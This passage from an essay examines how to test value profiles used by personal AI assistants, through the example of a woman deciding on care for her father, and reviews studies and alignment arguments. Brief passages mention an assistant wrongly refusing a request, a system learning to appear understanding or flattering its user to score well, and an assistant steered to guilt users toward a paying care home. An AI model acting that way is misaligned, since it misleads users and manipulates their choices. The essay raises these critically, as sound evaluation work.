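To check coverage, the developer could ask 40 people with ageing parents about a hard decision they faced, and have two coders list the values in the reasons people give. The developer might reasonably require the profile to cover at least every value that four or more of the 40 mention. If the profile omits any of these values, the assistant may treat them as unimportant. The developer could add questions about them, or have the assistant ask about them when they come up.

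Audits can have the same problem. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities relevant to European regulation. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned models' tendency to make things up, and none concerned evading human oversight.

Marta's profile should also lead to much the same advice next month. The developer could have a few hundred users fill in the questionnaire twice, four weeks apart, and correlate the two sets of scores. Suppose people's scores for each value have a standard deviation of one point and correlate at .80 over the month. Marta's benevolence score is 0.5 above her self-direction score. If that is the true gap and the measurement errors are independent, self-direction would score higher than benevolence about one time in five. With a correlation of .50, this would happen nearly one time in three. Benevolence and power,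 which are four points apart, would practically never switch order.

A correlation of .80 therefore seems a sensible minimum for advising an individual, and even then the assistant should treat a gap of half a point as a tie. A lower correlation may mean that the questions are unreliable, that people's moods affect their answers, or that people have changed their minds. If her father falls again, Marta may care more about safety from then on, so the assistant should ask her about a changed score before averaging it with earlier ones.

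A harder test is whether the profile agrees with one made by another method. The developer could ask Marta to explain some past decisions in her own words, then have a researcher who hasn't seen her questionnaire write a second profile from her explanations. Even strangers' profiles tend to look alike, so a good measure is how often judges who are given Marta's questionnaire profile can pick out her second profile from a set of ten users' profiles. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time, and a 50% success rate across all users seems a modest standard. If the judges do no better than guessing, the first profile may only reflect how Marta answers questionnaires.

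A profile can pass this test and still be wrong. If Marta feels guilty about her father on both occasions, both profiles may overstate how much she would give up for him. Caban makes a similar point about raters who agree on how to score a distorted test.

### Predicting choices in new conflicts

For a personal assistant, the most informative test is whether the profile predicts choices that were not used to build it. The developer could give 300 people with ageing parents 20 new choices each, such as one between a safe home far from a parent's friends and a familiar flat with steep stairs. The developer would then check whether the profile predicts the answers better than three simpler predictors: the most common answer; the person's age, sex and family situation; and four of the person's earlier choices.

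The profile should beat the best of these by more than chance could explain. The developer has to judge how much more is enough. A gain of three percentage points might justify a short questionnaire, but it would hardly justify an assistant that reads years of Marta's messages. If the profile doesn't predict better by enough, the developer should use the simpler predictor, which may also need less information about her.

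Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *VALUEFLOW*. They used 5% of the data in OpinionQA, the collection of US opinion surveys, to build value profiles of 22 demographic groups. Three models then predicted each group's most common answers from a prompt that only named the group, from a profile based on Schwartz's values, or from a profile based on duties such as keeping promises.

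| Model | Group named | Profile of Schwartz's values | Profile of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 56.5% | 58.6% | 59.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 53.2% | 57.8% | 56.3% |
| GLM-4 32B | 57.5% | 58.2% | 59.4% |

The profiles improved predictions on average, but not for every kind of group. About three quarters of Phi-4's gain from Schwartz's values came from groups defined by race or religion. GLM-4's predictions got slightly worse for four of the eight kinds of group, including those defined by region and education. The comparison also favours the profiles because they contain information from the groups' own answers. A fairer test would also measure how well the models predict when given those answers directly. When Sorensen and colleagues did this for individuals, eight earlier ratings predicted new ones at least as well as a profile did.

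Researchers should also check a profile's predictions against what people later do. Marta may say she would take unpaid leave and then find that she can't afford it.

### Accuracy in different groups

An accurate overall prediction can hide large errors about individual groups. In an example from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, 80% of one group and 20% of another choose option A, but a model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. If the groups are the same size, the model's overall prediction of 50% is exactly right, even though its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

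The developer of Marta's assistant should therefore report how much profiles improve predictions separately by language, age, income and family background. At a minimum, profiles shouldn't make predictions worse for any group large enough to measure. Sample size matters because a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points in a random sample of 50 people and about 3 points in a sample of 1,000. If profiles fail for one group, the assistant should ask those users directly about their priorities until the developer has fixed the problem.

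The test should include questions that all groups answer alike. The survey of pluralistic alignment points out that a model which predicts differences on such questions is amplifying stereotypes. For instance, an assistant might correctly predict that two communities differ in how often parents move in with their children, but wrongly assume that they also differ in how much they care about a parent's comfort.

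Testing on simulated users can miss these problems. Caban describes a study that compared simulated shoppers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An AI agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the shoppers. The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the simulations were less accurate for the former group.

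### Changing one value

A profile should affect the advice it is relevant to and no other advice. To test this, the developer could raise Marta's security score from +0.2 to +1.5, ask the assistant the same 100 questions with each profile, and have people who don't know which profile was used for which answer mark where the recommendation changed. The assistant's replies also vary by chance, so the developer should run the original profile twice to see how often the recommendation changes when the profile stays the same.

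Suppose 10% of recommendations change by chance between the two runs with the original profile. It would be a good result if, after the edit, 50% changed on questions about falls and stairs and 12% on other questions, such as how Marta shares costs with her brother. If 40% changed on the other questions, the assistant might be treating the security score as a sign that she is generally anxious. If the rate stayed near 10% on all questions, the assistant would not be using the score. Five percentage points above the chance rate seems a tolerable limit for unwanted changes, but facts such as the safe dose of a sleeping pill should never change.

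Kim and colleagues tested how closely models follow instructions about values. They gave 500 prompts to ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and told the models to favour or reject a value, slightly or strongly. They did this for 32 values. Another model ranked each reply among five reference texts that ranged from opposing the value to supporting it, and the researchers converted the rankings into a score from −10 to 10. They used rankings because direct ratings were erratic. In a check on existing texts, judge models disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed a value in 48% of cases when they rated it, and still disagreed in 29% when they ranked it.

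Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the models that changed most, even when told to reject benevolence. Phi-4 and Claude barely changed when given that instruction, which may be what their developers intended. Among the values, conformity hardly changed in either direction, and hedonism was easier to raise than to lower.

Setting several values at once was harder still. The effects of compatible values roughly added up, but when values were opposed, the models tended to follow one instruction and neglect the other. When Kim and colleagues set five values at different strengths, the strongest one largely determined the reply. With universalism set strongest, conformity could even fall when the model was told to favour it slightly. An assistant with Marta's profile might follow benevolence and neglect self-direction, though the two are almost equally important to her.

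Gemma 3 27B, the judge in these experiments, was also one of the ten models tested. It was one of the most responsive, so another judge needs to check its result. In a separate study, 25 human evaluators agreed with the order of the reference texts in 85% of pairs. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The scores measure which values a reply expresses and don't assess whether its advice is good.

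A model can also overshoot. Suppose that 60% of a group would choose home care, and that a model chooses it 40% of the time by default and 90% of the time when told to answer as a member of the group. The model has moved in the right direction, but its error has grown from 20 points to 30. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* proposes measuring the improvement as

improvement = distance from the group before − distance from the group after

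Here it is 20 − 30 = −10 points. A developer who checked only whether the instruction had an effect would have counted this as a success.

### Asking the user

Marta should see both her profile and the advice based on it. She could correct errors that none of the other tests would catch, but her approval alone isn't enough, because people also approve of flattering descriptions. The developer could show users two pieces of advice, one based on their own profile and one based on a stranger's, without saying which is which. If users prefer the advice based on their own profile only half the time, as they would by guessing, their approval isn't evidence that the profile fits them. Having them choose their own 65% of the time might be a reasonable target.

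*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for a related purpose. The paper starts with an example in which a digital assistant refuses a student's request for more time because its user has refused such requests before. The user would have granted this one because the student had a family emergency. The questionnaire, called the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, is meant to detect such failures from the user's perspective.

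The scale was developed from 1,429 questionnaire items used in earlier research. Seven experts helped cut these to 106, which 607 people rated after watching or reading a scenario, such as a ride in a self-driving car. The final scale has 13 items. Eight concern understanding, for example whether the system "can put itself in my shoes", and five concern whether its actions fit what the user wanted. Both parts were internally consistent in a new sample of 259 people (alpha = .89 and .91).

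In another test, some people saw a car turn left carefully and others saw one take a risk. If the ratings follow bell curves, a person who saw the careful car would give a higher rating than a person who saw the risky one about 72% of the time for actions, but only 57% of the time for understanding. The scale therefore responds to what a system does, and its two parts, actions and understanding, are not interchangeable.

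It's less clear that the scale measures values. In a second comparison, the badly aligned system was a travel assistant that planned a trip to London, Ontario, instead of London, England, and ignored the user's budget. Confusing two cities is a factual mistake, whatever the assistant's values. Scores for actions also correlated at .67 with trust in a system's reliability and competence. The scale's division into two parts may partly reflect wording. All five items about actions are negative, such as rejecting what the system preferred to do, and all eight about understanding are positive. The researchers dropped the only positively worded item about actions because it performed badly.

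The scale would be useful for comparing two versions of Marta's assistant after real conversations. A score of 4 out of 5 means little by itself, because nobody has collected typical scores. The evidence comes from short scenarios and English-speaking participants in the United States and Britain. Hegemann and colleagues didn't test whether people give the same answers later. They suggest that developers could try using the scale to train models, but warn that a system might "learn to appear understanding rather than to understand". For example, an assistant that always agreed with Marta about her father could score very well.

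### From measured values to what a system should do

Even if Marta's profile passes every test, it only describes her. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad divide the alignment problem into a normative part, which values AI systems should follow, and a technical part, how to make systems follow them. More accurate measurement doesn't solve the normative part. The assistant can't determine from Marta's high benevolence score whether it should encourage her to give up her job, and her father, who has the most at stake, has no profile.

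A common approach is to have the system satisfy the user's preferences, whatever they are. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are often incomplete. For example, Marta may be unable to say whether a care home or her spare room would be better for her father. This needn't mean that she finds them equally good. If she did, a €50 discount on the care home would settle the matter, but it probably wouldn't. A system that gives each option a single number can't represent this incompleteness, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

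Preferences also change, and not always because people learn something. Someone who has looked after others since childhood may have stopped wanting time for herself. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, notes that preferences vary in how well they reflect people's needs. The system could instead aim for what Marta would want if she were better informed, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept as a partial solution. This works if she doesn't know that the state would pay for a carer, but not if her values change through habit or by choice, because the new values may be no better informed than the old ones.

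They propose instead to align a system with standards for its role, which the people affected should negotiate. A good assistant admits when it is unsure what the user wants, doesn't pretend that hard choices have an obvious answer, lets the user's values develop, and respects other people. Marta's assistant would explain what each option involves, ask what her father wants, and leave the decision to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept preferences as a target for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade price against comfort. Choosing a stairlift for Marta's father might be such a task, but choosing where he should live isn't.

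They also argue that developers already do something like this. People who rate a model's replies usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not what they want for themselves, so their ratings are evidence about a standard. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts this argument.

But people also disagree about standards. Smart and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcus Arvan's point that both the public and moral theorists persistently disagree about moral values and principles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people only need to agree on limits for each kind of system, which is easier than agreeing on everything they want. This reply is convincing for a rule against deceiving users but less so for family care, where people disagree about how much a daughter owes her father, and any negotiation favours those with the most power. A profile is therefore best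 used only as evidence about Marta's priorities, within rules that also protect her father.

The same gap exists for populations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most raters overlook some form of discrimination, a system trained on their average judgment will overlook it too. They suggest giving more weight to the judgments of people harmed by that discrimination. That may well be right, but the system would no longer reproduce public opinion, and its developer should disclose this.

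### Comparing reasons

A developer could ask people for their reasons and have them compare those reasons, instead of adding up scores. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines a value by what a person pays attention to in a choice because it matters in itself. By that definition, "autonomy" is too vague. Marta's version might be to look for decisions her father can still make alone, and for signs that he is hiding a problem to spare her. An assistant can act on that more easily than on a score of +1.2.

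They tried this with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as what a Christian girl who is considering an abortion should do. GPT-4 interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider, and when they answered with slogans, it asked about choices in their own lives. For 97% of participants, the interview produced a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to.

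GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. One value counts as wiser than another if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second, because the first clarifies what mattered about the second or balances it with something else. This produced a "moral graph" of 85 values with 100 links between them. Participants saw where their own value was in the graph, and 89% considered its position fair.

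The method also gave weight to experience. Women who had considered an abortion mentioned "informed autonomy" more often than any other value, and it rose in the ranking as more people took part, although nobody had labelled these women as experts. This is encouraging, but it is a single case.

The stories are the weakest part. Klingefjord and colleagues told GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have agreed because the story was persuasive. The researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result. Showing some participants a story in which the person changes in the opposite direction would test how much the storytelling affects their answers. If participants called both directions wiser, the links would mean very little.

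A deeper objection is that if most people believed that daughters should give up work for their parents, the graph could rank that value highly even if it were wrong. Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in holding that people can recognise one step as an improvement without a final rule for what is right. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands such a rule, but it doesn't show that the majority recognises improvements correctly.

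In some conflicts, there may be no wiser value that both sides accept. If Marta's brother wants to sell their father's flat and she wants to keep it, one of them will lose. Klingefjord and colleagues say their process has no answer to such conflicts, and suggest voting or separate models for different people. Their study covered only one country, and they hadn't yet found out whether users would prefer a model trained on the graph. Asking for reasons is still a good way to improve a profile, because Marta can explain or reject a reason much more easily than a number.

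### Consent and misuse

The better a profile predicts Marta's choices, the more useful it is to anyone who wants to influence them. A care home could pay the assistant's developer to recommend the home to people with high benevolence scores, in words that make them feel guilty about the alternatives. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) responds to a similar warning from a critic, Queloz, that personal AI advisers could manipulate their users when power is unequal. Lang replies that the proposed design should rule out interference by third parties if developers follow it, but a developer that earns money from care homes has a reason not to follow it.

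Consent should apply to one use at a time. If Marta fills in a questionnaire so that an AI assistant can advise her about her father, she hasn't agreed to let her employer or an insurer see the result. She should be able to read, correct and delete the profile, and to use the assistant without one. Profiles inferred from messages need particular care, because Marta might not know they exist and her messages reveal things about her father's health that he never agreed to share. Keeping the scores but deleting the messages would reduce the risk, as would collecting only information that improves predictions.

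An assistant may also fill gaps in a profile with stereotypes. It could assume that Marta will do the caring herself because she is a woman and a nurse. The developer can test for this by changing "daughter" to "son" in the same request and checking whether the advice changes. Any consistent difference would need a good explanation, such as a legal rule that treats sons and daughters differently.

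Even an accurate profile can hold someone back. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a snapshot of people's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. If the assistant always presents the most self-sacrificing option first, Marta may choose it more often, and the assistant may then count her choices as proof that the profile is right. The developer could break this loop by leaving the profile out of a random tenth of conversations and comparing her choices in those with her choices in the rest. The profile should also expire, perhaps after six months, and the assistant should ask again after any major change, such as her father's move.
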